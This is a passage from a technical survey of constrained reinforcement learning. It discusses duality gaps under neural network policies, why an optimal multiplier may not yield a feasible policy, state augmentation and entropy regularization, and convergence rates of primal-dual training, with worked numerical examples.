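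1. Lower the limit from d to d − κ and take the best unrestricted policy. Its reward is P(d − κ).
2. Replace this policy with the network's approximation. The cost rises by at most κ, so the network policy meets the original limit. The reward falls by at most B_r0 ε/(1 − γ)².
3. Let λ_κ be the optimal multiplier for the stricter problem. By the tangent argument from the zero-gap proof, P* ≤ P(d − κ) + λ_κ κ, so the stricter limit costs at most λ_κ κ in reward.

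Adding the two losses gives

P_θ* ≥ P* − (B_r0 + λ_κ B_r) ε/(1 − γ)².

With several costs, the sum of the multipliers replaces λ_κ. The network's dual value is at least P_θ* by weak duality. It is at most P* because the network's dual problem maximizes over fewer policies than the unrestricted one, whose value equals P*. The same expression therefore bounds both the network's duality gap and its loss relative to unrestricted policies.

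The argument needs a policy that meets the original limit with slack greater than κ. If a cautious policy π̄ has slack ξ, the bound on multipliers becomes

λ_κ ≤ (P(d − κ) − R(π̄)) / (ξ − κ),

which grows without limit as κ approaches ξ. With costs of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, κ is 100. If costs cannot be negative, no limit that matters leaves that much slack, and the argument cannot start.

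*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* applies the same reasoning to a policy that sees only its recent history. Suppose ignoring older history changes the totals by at most 0.5, the original problem has slack 11, and γ = 0.99. Tightening the limit by 0.5 then ensures that a policy meeting the tightened limit in the simplified problem also meets the original limit in the original problem. The loss is at most 0.5 from the approximation plus 10 from the tightening. Most of this possible loss comes from the multiplier, so the same approximation error can cause a larger loss when the limit is stricter.

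Safety requirements often leave very little slack. In the companion paper, Paternain and colleagues consider an agent that must stay inside a safe region for T steps with high probability. To guarantee this through a discounted constraint, the designer has to cap the discounted time outside the region at γᵀ times the permitted failure probability. For 100 steps, a failure probability of 5 percent and γ = 0.99, the cap is about 0.018 out of a possible 100. Even a perfectly safe policy has only that much slack. For κ to fit within it, ε would have to be below about 0.000002.

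If κ exceeds the slack, the network may have no policy within the limits, and the dual value may not show this. Paternain and colleagues state that D_θ* is minus infinity whenever no network policy is feasible, but there is a small counterexample. Suppose every action earns zero reward. Action A scores 1 on one measure and 0 on another, action B scores 0 and 1, and neither average score may exceed 0.6. Choosing A half the time meets both limits, but neither deterministic policy does. The dual value for the two deterministic policies is still 0, the same as for all mixtures, because allowing mixtures does not change the dual function. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) avoids the problem by assuming strict feasibility for the parametrized policies themselves. This implies strict feasibility for unrestricted policies, but the reverse does not hold.

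*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) shows that when each agent in a team has its own network, the error of the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual errors. Ten agents with an ε of 0.01 each can therefore have a joint error of up to 0.1. The paper also notes that such problems can have a positive duality gap even with unrestricted policies. Larger networks would not close that gap, because agents that randomize separately may be unable to blend two joint policies. For example, they cannot all follow plan A half the time and all follow plan B the other half.

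### When ε cannot be small

The definition of ε requires the network to be able to approximate every policy to within ε in every state. On a continuous state space, ordinary networks of any size cannot do this with ε below 1. For example, suppose a policy always chooses A when the state is below 0.5 and B otherwise. A network's action probabilities normally change continuously with the state, so they are almost identical just to the left and right of 0.5. If the network chooses A with probability q near 0.5, its error is about 2(1 − q) on the left and 2q on the right. These sum to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

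Universal approximation theorems are consistent with this. They show that large enough networks can approximate continuous functions everywhere, or discontinuous ones on average. But a policy with a sharp switch is discontinuous, and ε measures the error at the worst state, so the theorems don't guarantee a small ε for such a policy. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) concludes from the theorem that its duality gap is approximately zero, and that larger networks can make the error arbitrarily small. This holds for a finite set of states, where a large enough network can treat each state separately, but fails for continuous state spaces.

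In their reply to the reviews, Paternain and colleagues defended the definition by arguing that it adds up errors over actions, which is milder than requiring every probability density to be close. The reviewer accepted this but objected that the bound "is still worst-case over the states".

The output layer can be a more basic limitation. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean of the action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution. Suppose a robot should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, with little variation on each side. A bell curve can match one side well and miss the other, which gives an error of about 1. If it covers both sides instead, it will often steer the robot into the obstacle. This matters especially for constrained problems, whose best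 policies may have to randomize between two quite different actions.

The derivation of the bound on P_θ* needs much less than universality, because the network only has to approximate one policy, the best one under the stricter limit. The lemma's proof also counts action errors only in the states that this policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. One can therefore replace ε with the network's average error over those visits. A sharp switch between actions then adds little to the error if the policy spends little time near the boundary between them. The weaker condition does not remove the horizon factor. In the button example, the best policy visits only one state, and the network is wrong by the full 0.01 there.

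*Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) also relies on an average error. According to the paper, strong duality is central to convergence proofs for policies stored as tables but does not hold for general parametrizations. Its proof instead compares the network with the unrestricted problem, where strong duality holds.

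The error ε_bias measures how much the network's limits restrict the updates it can make. An action's advantage is the amount by which its long-run Lagrangian reward exceeds the policy's average. ε_bias bounds the mean squared error when the gradients of the network's log-probabilities are used to reproduce these advantages, over the states and actions of the best unrestricted policy. It is zero for a softmax policy with separate parameters for every state and action, and positive for a class that leaves out some stochastic policies.

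Bai and colleagues prove that the average reward per step, over all policies in a training run, falls short of the unrestricted optimum by at most √ε_bias plus terms that shrink with longer training. The bound on the average constraint violation has a similar term, √ε_bias multiplied by the slack of a known cautious policy. If ε_bias is 0.0001, the lasting shortfall in reward is up to 0.01 per step, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, or up to 1 on the discounted scale of 100. This is far more useful than a bound of 600, but only if ε_bias stays small for every setting of the weights and every multiplier in the permitted range. Bai and colleagues say ε_bias can be assumed negligible for a rich neural network, but they do not measure it.

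Even if a good approximation exists, training may not find it. The NeurIPS reviewer also noted that the accuracy promised by universal approximation is hard to achieve in practice, even for sufficiently expressive networks. Paternain and colleagues treat this training error separately. They assume that, for every multiplier, training reaches a Lagrangian value within a fixed distance of the network's best, and they add that distance to their convergence bound. The reviewer found this assumption unrealistic for deep learning.

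### Coarser policies on the bridge grid

The two-bridge grid experiment directly tests what happens when policies become cruder. Paternain and colleagues added it after a reviewer asked for an experiment. The agent's policy was a table with separate probabilities for moving up, down, left and right in each cell. To limit the policy, they merged cells into blocks and gave every cell in a block the same probabilities. The agent then could not, for instance, move up in one cell of a block and right in the next, except by chance.

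The duality gap widened as the blocks grew, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. Merging cells can only lower P_θ* and D_θ*, but it need not widen the gap between them, as the network limited to a 0.2 chance of A showed.

The experiment supports the idea that the gap depends on what the policy can express, but it provides little evidence about the formula. If two cells share their probabilities, a target policy may require a different move in each, and the best compromise is to choose each move half the time. This gives ε = 1 even for the smallest blocks. For blocks of four or more cells, the hardest target uses all four moves and the best compromise is to choose them equally often, so ε is 1.5 however large the block is. The worst-case ε is therefore the same for a mild restriction as for one that makes the task impossible. The gap depends more on whether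 cells along a good route need different moves, and the average error over a good policy's visits comes closer to measuring this.

Paternain and colleagues also used the grid to separate the effects of a limited policy from those of inexact training. Using an unmerged table, they replaced the exact route search before each multiplier update with a single policy gradient step (a small change of the probabilities in the direction that raises the Lagrangian). The gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero instead of reaching it, although the agent still learned to cross the safe bridge. A gap measured in a larger experiment could therefore come from either a limited policy or inexact training, which need different remedies.

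### Supervised learning has no horizon factor

A parallel result covers ordinary supervised learning, where a model maps inputs to predictions and its outputs do not affect later inputs. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, minimize one average loss while keeping others below set limits. A limit might require a classifier to treat groups of people similarly, or to remain accurate when someone tampers with its inputs. Since they minimize, their dual value D* lies below the constrained optimum P*, and both values refer to the models that the network can express. Their bound is

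P* − (1 + ‖μ‖₁) Mν ≤ D* ≤ P*.

Here μ contains the multipliers for a problem with limits tightened by Mν, and M is the most a loss can change per unit change in the prediction. The error ν measures how closely the network can match any blend of its own functions, on average over the data. If M = 1, ν = 0.01 and the multipliers add up to 5, the gap is at most 0.06.

This bound improves on the reinforcement learning one in three ways. It directly bounds the duality gap among the network's own models. It uses an average error, so a sharp boundary between two predictions matters only in proportion to the data near it. It also requires the network to match only blends of its own functions, which may be a much smaller class than all possible functions. A model class that contains all its blends, such as linear models with unrestricted weights, has ν = 0 and no duality gap under the theorem's other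 conditions, even if its predictions are poor.

One of those conditions is that some network model meets every limit with slack greater than Mν, as in the derivation for policies. The losses must also be convex or, for classification with non-convex losses, no single input may have positive probability within a class. This is similar to the condition that removes the need for randomized policies. In the non-convex case, the blends must also include any function that follows one blend on part of the input space and another blend elsewhere.

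Chamon and colleagues interpret the multipliers as a measure of how hard the requirements are to meet. A richer network reduces the approximation error ν but needs more data to train reliably. Strict requirements magnify both ν and the error from limited data, so Chamon and colleagues suggest that designers with little data consider relaxing the requirements as well as using a simpler model.

The missing horizon factor explains most of the difference in size between the two bounds. When γ is zero, only the first decision counts, and the corrected bound for policies is also 0.06 for an ε of 0.01. Treating a language model's whole response as a single action has the same effect, but ε then measures the error over complete responses. By the lemma's step-by-step argument, an error of 0.001 in each next-token distribution can grow to 0.5 over 500 tokens.

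## Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

At λ = 1 in the two-action example, all policies tie, so a solver may return "always A", which breaks the limit, or "always B", which earns nothing. Primal recovery means using an optimal multiplier to find a policy that meets the limits and earns close to the best possible reward. A zero duality gap is not enough for this, because it guarantees only that the optimal policy is among the tied ones.

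### Why ties are common

Let π* be an optimal policy for the constrained problem and λ* an optimal multiplier. If the duality gap is zero, then

P* = D(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = P* − λ*(C(π*) − d) ≥ P*.

The last step holds because π* meets the limit. The chain begins and ends with P*, so every inequality in it is an equality, and π* must maximize the Lagrangian at λ*. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states this result and stresses that the converse fails. A policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* is optimal only if it also meets the limit and, when λ* is positive, uses all of it. "Always A" exceeds the limit, and "always B" leaves some of it unused.

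Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also explain why such ties should be common. For a fixed multiplier, maximizing the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Constrained problems often have only randomized optimal policies. In those problems, at least one policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* solves the constrained problem, and at least one does not.

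### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that must watch two regions, R1 and R2. From a neutral place, R0, it must move to R1 or R2. From either region, it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. All quantities are long-run averages instead of discounted totals.

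Since the two regions take up at least two thirds of the time, the agent can spend at most a third at R0. It achieves this by choosing each allowed action with probability 1/2. Every place then receives visitors at the same rate as it loses them when the agent spends a third of its time there. (Other randomized policies also work. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can go from R0 to R1 with probability p, leave R1 with probability p and leave R2 with probability 1 − p.)

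The combined reward for a step is 1 at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2, each minus the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3.

| Weights | Best policy for the combined reward | Time at R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay at R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ > 1 and λ₂ > λ₁ | Stay at R2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Any policy | Any attainable shares |

None of the policies in the first three rows covers both regions. When both weights are 1, every step gives the same reward wherever the agent is, and the dual function equals 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This is also the best attainable share of time at R0, so the duality gap is zero and these are the optimal multipliers. But every policy then has the same combined reward, so finding a good one among the maximizers means solving the original problem again.

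### Drawing from past policies

Dual descent produces a sequence of policies, and their average cost approaches the limit even if no single policy respects it. In each round, the update adds η(C(π) − d) to the multiplier, where η is the step size, and the floor at zero can only raise the result. So if the multiplier starts at zero and equals λ_T after T rounds,

average excess cost ≤ λ_T / (ηT).

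If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the two-action example, with a step size of 0.4 and ties going to A, the first five rounds return A and raise the multiplier from 0 to 1. After that, A and B alternate. The average cost over 105 rounds is about 0.524, which is 0.024 above the limit.

A designer can deploy this average by saving every policy and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy that is running may violate it badly. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, add that randomizing makes a system's decisions harder to explain. In the monitoring problem, the agent could draw a policy that alternates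 between R0 and R1 with probability 2/3, and one that stays at R2 with probability 1/3. On average over the draw, it would spend a third of its time in each region, but an agent that draws once and keeps its policy will always neglect either R1 or R2.

Averaging occupation measures gives a single policy instead. Suppose the saved policies alternate between R0 and R1 a third of the time, alternate between R0 and R2 a third of the time, stay at R1 a sixth of the time, and stay at R2 a sixth of the time. The agent has six possible moves (two from each place), and each makes up a sixth of the average measure. Dividing each move's share by the fraction of time spent in the place where it starts gives every move a probability of 1/2, which is the optimal policy.

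With long-run averages, this conversion can fail if the blended policy cannot travel between all the places. For the 2/3 and 1/3 blend above, it gives a policy that never reaches R2 from R0. Discounting removes this problem because the occupation measure then includes the trip from the starting point.

A more basic obstacle with large networks is that averaging their parameters does not average their policies, so the designer needs another way to describe the average policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this a hard problem in itself, unless one stores the whole sequence of parameters. For a language model, using the exact average policy would require running every saved model at every token.

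### Updating the multiplier during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore do not try to recover one fixed policy. Their method, state augmentation, adds the multiplier to the state and trains a single network to choose actions for every multiplier.

1. During training, the algorithm samples states and multipliers and trains the network to maximize the combined reward for whichever multiplier it receives. The multiplier does not follow the dual update at this stage.
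2. During deployment, the network stays fixed. The multiplier starts at zero, the agent acts for a set number of steps, and the multiplier then rises if the agent fell short of its requirement and falls otherwise. This cycle continues for as long as the agent runs.

The guarantee assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards, a policy that is optimal for each multiplier, and unbiased estimates of the long-run averages in each cycle. Under these assumptions, the time averages meet all the requirements with probability one. With one constraint, the expected reward falls short of P* by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the distance between the constrained reward and its required level at any step. A smaller step size reduces this loss, but the earlier bound on average excess implies that early violations then take longer to offset.

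In the monitoring problem, the multiplier λ₁ acts as a memory of how far the agent is behind on watching R1. When λ₁ passes 1 and exceeds λ₂, the agent switches from leaving R1 immediately to staying there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues simulated 1,000 cycles of ten steps. No cycle met the requirement exactly, but the time spent at R1 averaged a third. An agent with memory does not need to randomize, since repeating the loop R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 gives each place a third of the time.

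They also tested a larger version with four regions in a continuous square, which the agent had to visit at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. The reward was zero everywhere, so the test provides no evidence about near-optimal reward.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to up to 1,000 agents that share a limit on electricity use. Each agent exchanges its multiplier with its neighbours during deployment. Without this exchange, the agents stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. With it, they met both the capacity limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2 percent of a centralized controller's. The method requires that agents' actions not affect one another's states,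 and it permits temporary violations.

Temporary violations may be acceptable on a power grid, but they are harder to accept in a chatbot. There, the method would make up for harmful answers to some users by being more cautious with later ones. The average would meet the limit, but the earlier users would still have received harmful answers.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) presents A-Lag, a method that adjusts a multiplier, λ, during deployment without training for every value of it. A-Lag takes a fixed transformer policy, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and then rescales the probabilities. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it stayed below. Compared with the same kind of policy without this adjustment, A-Lag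 had a lower average cost in all five test environments and a lower average return in four. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that costs stay within the budget, partly because ĉ excludes costs beyond the next step.

### Making the maximizer unique

A-Lag shifts probabilities gradually as λ changes, whereas an exact maximizer in the two-action example jumps from A to B. A smooth response of this kind can be built into the training problem by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. With a bonus weight of τ, the Lagrangian of the two-action example becomes

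p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ + τ(−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)).

This function is strictly concave in p (its negative is strongly convex), so it has one maximizer, p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)). At λ = 1 the maximizer is p = 0.5, which is exactly the mixture needed to meet the limit. If the limit were 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the optimal multiplier would be about 1.085, and its policy would again meet the limit exactly.

Training only finds an approximately optimal multiplier, which can introduce error into the policy. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) prove in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* that if the dual value is within ε of its minimum, the policy's reward loss and constraint violation are at most of order √ε. They assume strict feasibility, strong duality for the problem with the entropy bonus, and a minimum rate at which every policy visits each state.

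Lu and colleagues remove the assumption about visits and show how the error depends on τ. If the dual value is within Δ of its minimum, the constraint violation is at most of order √(Δ/τ). The loss of reward, measured against the original problem without the bonus, is at most of order √(Δ/τ) + τ.

Because of the square root, keeping the constraint violation small requires a much smaller dual error. In the two-action example, a small violation is about √(Δ/(2τ)), where Δ is the dual error. With τ = 0.1, a violation of 0.01 corresponds to a dual error of only 0.00002. A smaller bonus distorts the objective less but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. If λ is 0.01 too high, p falls by about 0.025 when τ = 0.1, but by about 0.23 when τ = 0.01.

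A KL penalty can play the same role for language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that, for a fixed multiplier, the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model.

### How far a network can miss its limits

A unique maximizer over unrestricted policies still leaves the question of what a limited network returns. Elenter and colleagues answer it for supervised learning, where the aim is to minimize one average loss while keeping m others at or below zero. They compare any network that minimizes the Lagrangian at the network problem's own optimal multipliers with the best unrestricted predictor. Their bound relies on these assumptions:

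- All losses are convex in the predictions and change by at most M per unit change in the prediction. Their slopes also change at a limited rate, β. Convexity in the network's weights is not necessary.
- The main loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ₀, which makes the unrestricted minimizer unique.
- Some predictor meets every constraint with slack and also has strictly lower constraint losses than the solutions being compared.
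- The network can approximate every predictor in the unrestricted class to within ν on average over the data.
- At the optimum, no constraint's gradient is a combination of the others. A constant σ measures how far this is from failing.

If Λ is the sum of the network problem's optimal multipliers, and Δ is the larger of Λ and the corresponding sum for the unrestricted problem, then no constraint loss differs from that of the best unrestricted predictor by more than

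Γ = M [1 + (M/σ)(β/μ₀)(1 + Δ)] √(2m(Mν/μ₀)(1 + Λ)).

Since the best unrestricted predictor meets every constraint, Γ also bounds the violation. The main loss differs from the network's constrained optimum by at most the sum of (1 + Λ)Mν, the bound on the duality gap, and ΛΓ.

Suppose there is one constraint, M, β, μ₀ and σ all equal 1, both multiplier sums are 5, and ν = 0.01. The bound of Chamon and colleagues then limits the duality gap to at most 0.06, but the violation bound Γ is about 2.4. Reducing Γ to 0.06 would require a ν of about 0.000006. The theorem establishes the non-obvious result that a richer network makes recovery easier, but it provides little numerical assurance for realistic networks.

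Elenter and colleagues also extend the result to training with approximate minimization and noisy constraint estimates. The extended result applies to the round whose multiplier gives the best dual value, which may not be the last.

Their experiment is more encouraging than the bound. They trained a small network on the COMPAS data to predict whether people would reoffend, with constraints that kept the prediction from changing much when a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85 percent of iterations. But the violations were small, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration gave a network that nearly met the constraints. The final network was about as accurate, and satisfied the constraints about as well, as picking a past network at random for each prediction. Increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest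 violation by up to a factor of ten.

These results do not carry over directly to constrained reinforcement learning. Expected reward is linear in the occupation measure, so μ₀ is zero and the bound becomes infinite. In the two-action example, a policy class with no approximation error can still return "always A", so the failure is not just an artifact of the bound. An entropy bonus or KL penalty adds the missing curvature, but a result for policies would also have to account for how actions affect later states.

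### Fixed weights or explicit constraints

The same ties matter when choosing whether to give the cost a fixed weight or to set a limit and let training adjust the weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude from the monitoring problem that constraints can specify tasks that no fixed combination of rewards can. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues more broadly that fixed weights are the wrong default in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

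The main example is minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 (or any other limit between 0 and 1). The solution is x = π/6. With a fixed weight c, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x. For c below 1, the minimizer is x = π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1, it is x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but has the worst value of the original objective. At c = 1, both points are minimizers.

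This failure is worse than the one in the monitoring problem, where the right policy was at least among the tied policies. Here the right policy is never among them, because there is a duality gap between the constrained optimum of about 0.87 and the dual value of 0.5. Adjusting the multiplier during training does not help by itself, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the plain Lagrangian method fails to converge on this example. They recover the solution at all eight limits they tested by damping the multiplier updates.

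Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that this damping is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on violations, here (k/2)(sin x − 0.5)². At x = π/6 and the correct multiplier, the ordinary Lagrangian curves downwards, so gradient descent moves away from the solution. The quadratic term adds upward curvature, which makes the solution a local minimum when k is above about 1.54. The same term would break the tie in the two-action example without an entropy bonus, since it penalizes every mixture except p = 0.5.

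Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed weights take many training runs to tune. When they trained a network with half of its parameters removed, searching over weights took seven full runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of this target, while 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for the multiplier. Accuracy was 84 percent with the constrained method and 74 percent with the fixed weight that met the requirement most closely. The grid was coarse, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search would probably find a suitable weight.

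Stated limits also help with accountability, because anyone can check them and raising one visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

Fixed weights make most sense when there is no real threshold, such as when a designer wants somewhat shorter responses but has no particular length in mind. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that fixed weights fit standard training software and often give adequate results, while constrained methods can oscillate and add settings to tune. Fixed weights also have a theoretical justification in convex problems, where the constrained solution minimizes the weighted objective at the right weight. Chamon and colleagues note that good penalties are straightforward to find in such problems but take trial and error with neural networks.

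An entropy bonus or KL penalty strengthens the case for fixed weights, because a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier then gives the same unrestricted policy as the constraint. A designer could find that weight in a few runs and keep it, so the reward wouldn't change during training. The weight may still need to be set precisely. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the policies that choose A between 10 and 90 percent of the time all have weights between about 0.78 and 1.22. With τ = 0.01, the range narrows to between 0.978 and 1.022. Doubling the scale of the reward model's scores would move the range to around 2, while the cost limit would stay the same.

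## How policies and multipliers behave during training

Designers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so they usually have to find it during training, along with the policy. Dual descent trains a policy almost to completion before each multiplier update. Primal-dual methods update both after every small step, which takes much less computation but is harder to analyse.

### What dual descent guarantees

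Paternain and colleagues prove that dual descent converges if, for every multiplier, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian value is within δ of the network's best. Let η be the multiplier's step size, B a bound on the squared excess cost, and ω a tolerance that the designer picks. Given strict feasibility, the dual value falls to at most

P* + ηB/2 + δ + ω

within (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηω) rounds, where λ₀ is the starting multiplier and λ* the network problem's optimal one. The reason is that a round that starts with a dual value above this level reduces the squared distance to λ* by at least 2ηω. The distance cannot become negative, so there can only be so many such rounds.

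The number of rounds can be very large. Suppose γ = 0.99 and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 100, and suppose the limit is 50. The excess is then at most 50, so B = 2,500. To keep both ηB/2 and ω at 1, the step size must be 0.0008. If the multiplier starts at 0 and its optimum is 5, the bound is 15,625 rounds, each a full reinforcement learning run. This is a worst case, but it shows why few people train networks this way.

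The theorem also bounds only the dual value. It doesn't establish whether the policy from the last round meets the limit, which is the problem of primal recovery. Ding and colleagues object to the δ assumption too, because it presupposes a solver for a nonconvex problem and it is unclear where that solver would come from.

### Changing both at once

Paternain and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs for primal-dual methods assume the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so the multiplier is practically constant while the policy updates and the method behaves like dual descent.

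Common software appears not to enforce the separation the proofs assume, in which the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the default step sizes in three reference implementations. The multiplier's step size is 0.05 in one and 0.035 in the other two, while the policy's is 0.0003 in all three, so the multiplier's is 117 to 167 times as large. This doesn't show that the multiplier actually moves faster, because the two step sizes aren't directly comparable. The multiplier's step size scales a constraint violation measured in units of cost, while the policy's scales a gradient in the network's weights. The policy also usually takes many gradient steps for each multiplier update.

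Ding and colleagues prove convergence without this separation for policies stored as a table of softmax scores, one for each state and action. Their method uses the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the weights. For a softmax table, each step exponentially reweights the actions, as in RRPO, based on the combined reward. The multiplier takes one ordinary step per round. With exact gradients, the average reward shortfall and the average constraint violation after T rounds are both at most of order 1/√T, regardless of the number of states and actions. When gradients are estimated from simulated episodes, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes.

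Both quantities are averages over the whole run, so the bound says little about any particular policy.

### Why the proofs don't need strong duality for networks

Bai and colleagues, among others, prove that training a network comes close to the unrestricted optimum. Their proofs do not rely on strong duality among the network's own policies. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*. The core of the argument has three steps.

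Let π* be the best unrestricted policy within the limit, πₜ and λₜ the policy and multiplier in round t, and v the average of C(πₜ) − d over the run. The algorithm keeps the multiplier between 0 and a cap M that is at least twice λ*, the optimal multiplier of the unrestricted problem.

1. Each policy step moves the network closer to π* by an amount that depends on how far L(πₜ, λₜ) falls short of L(π*, λₜ). Closeness here means the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that π* visits. This divergence cannot fall below zero, so the shortfall has to be small on average. What remains is √ε_bias, the error that comes from the network's limited updates, plus terms that shrink with training.
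2. The multiplier update has a similar property. For any fixed number μ between 0 and M, the average of (μ − λₜ)(C(πₜ) − d) is at most a term that shrinks with training. Since π* respects the limit, L(π*, λₜ) is at least P*. Combining these facts gives P* − (average reward) + μv ≤ e, where e contains √ε_bias and all the shrinking terms.
3. Setting μ = 0 bounds the reward shortfall by e. For the violation, set μ = M and use the tangent inequality from the zero-gap proof, R(π) ≤ P* + λ*(C(π) − d). This holds for every policy the network produces, because every network policy is also an unrestricted policy. Averaging it over the run gives (M − λ*)v ≤ e, and therefore v ≤ e/(M − λ*).

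Only the third step uses strong duality, and only for unrestricted policies. The network's own duality gap, D_θ* − P_θ*, doesn't appear. If e settles at 0.01 per step, λ* is 5 and M is 10, the average violation is at most 0.002.

These guarantees bound the average over a training run, so they can hold even when the duality gap is large, and they don't show that any single good network exists. In the two-action example with only deterministic policies, the average reward of dual descent approaches the unrestricted optimum of 0.5, but every policy that satisfies the constraint has zero reward.

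The assumptions in the first step are also strong. Naskar and Aggarwal, like several others, require that changing the weights in any direction alters the policy by some minimum amount (the Fisher matrix must not be degenerate). Most networks don't satisfy this condition. In the earlier two-weight example, the probability of choosing A depended only on the product uv, so doubling u and halving v didn't change the policy. Likewise, doubling a rectified linear unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Lu and colleagues note that the assumption fails even for log-linear policies, which are softmax policies whose scores are linear in the weights.

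### How fast the averages converge

Several papers improve the rate at which the shrinking terms vanish. Bai and colleagues bound the total shortfall in reward over T steps by a term of order T^(4/5), or T^(−1/5) per step on average. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reaches an error of ε with about 1/ε² samples for discounted problems, and states that no method can improve on this dependence on ε. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) obtains the corresponding rate for long-run averages if the learner knows the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state keeps affecting later states.

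Xu and colleagues use a linear critic, the component that estimates the long-run value of actions. According to Naskar and Aggarwal, the best earlier rate with a neural critic was T^(−1/4), which Satheesh and colleagues proved in 2026. Naskar and Aggarwal improve this to T^(−1/2). Training a neural critic thoroughly in every round takes too many samples, so they randomize the length of its training. Most rounds are short and a few are long, and they are weighted so that the average estimate is as accurate as one from a long round.

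| Result | Error after T samples | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | T^(−1/5) | 10 billion |
| Satheesh and colleagues | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Mondal and Aggarwal; Xu and colleagues; Naskar and Aggarwal | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and approximation errors, and the constants can be enormous. Mondal and Aggarwal's bound contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−7), which is 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.99. Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem makes the critic's width proportional to T, so a run of a million steps needs layers about a million units wide. Their theorem also keeps the critic's weights close to their starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model. The proofs show that primal-dual training can work in principle with networks, but the bounds can't be used to decide how long a real run should be.

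Most of these results also assume that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other under any policy. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2026) weakens this assumption by allowing states that the agent leaves for good, while keeping the best known rate for general parametrizations.

### Why training goes in circles

The policy and multiplier can swing widely during training even when their averages are good. In the two-action example, let p be the probability of A and z its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the natural policy gradient, z changes at a rate a(1 − λ) and the multiplier λ changes at a rate b(p − 0.5), where a and b are the speeds of the two updates.

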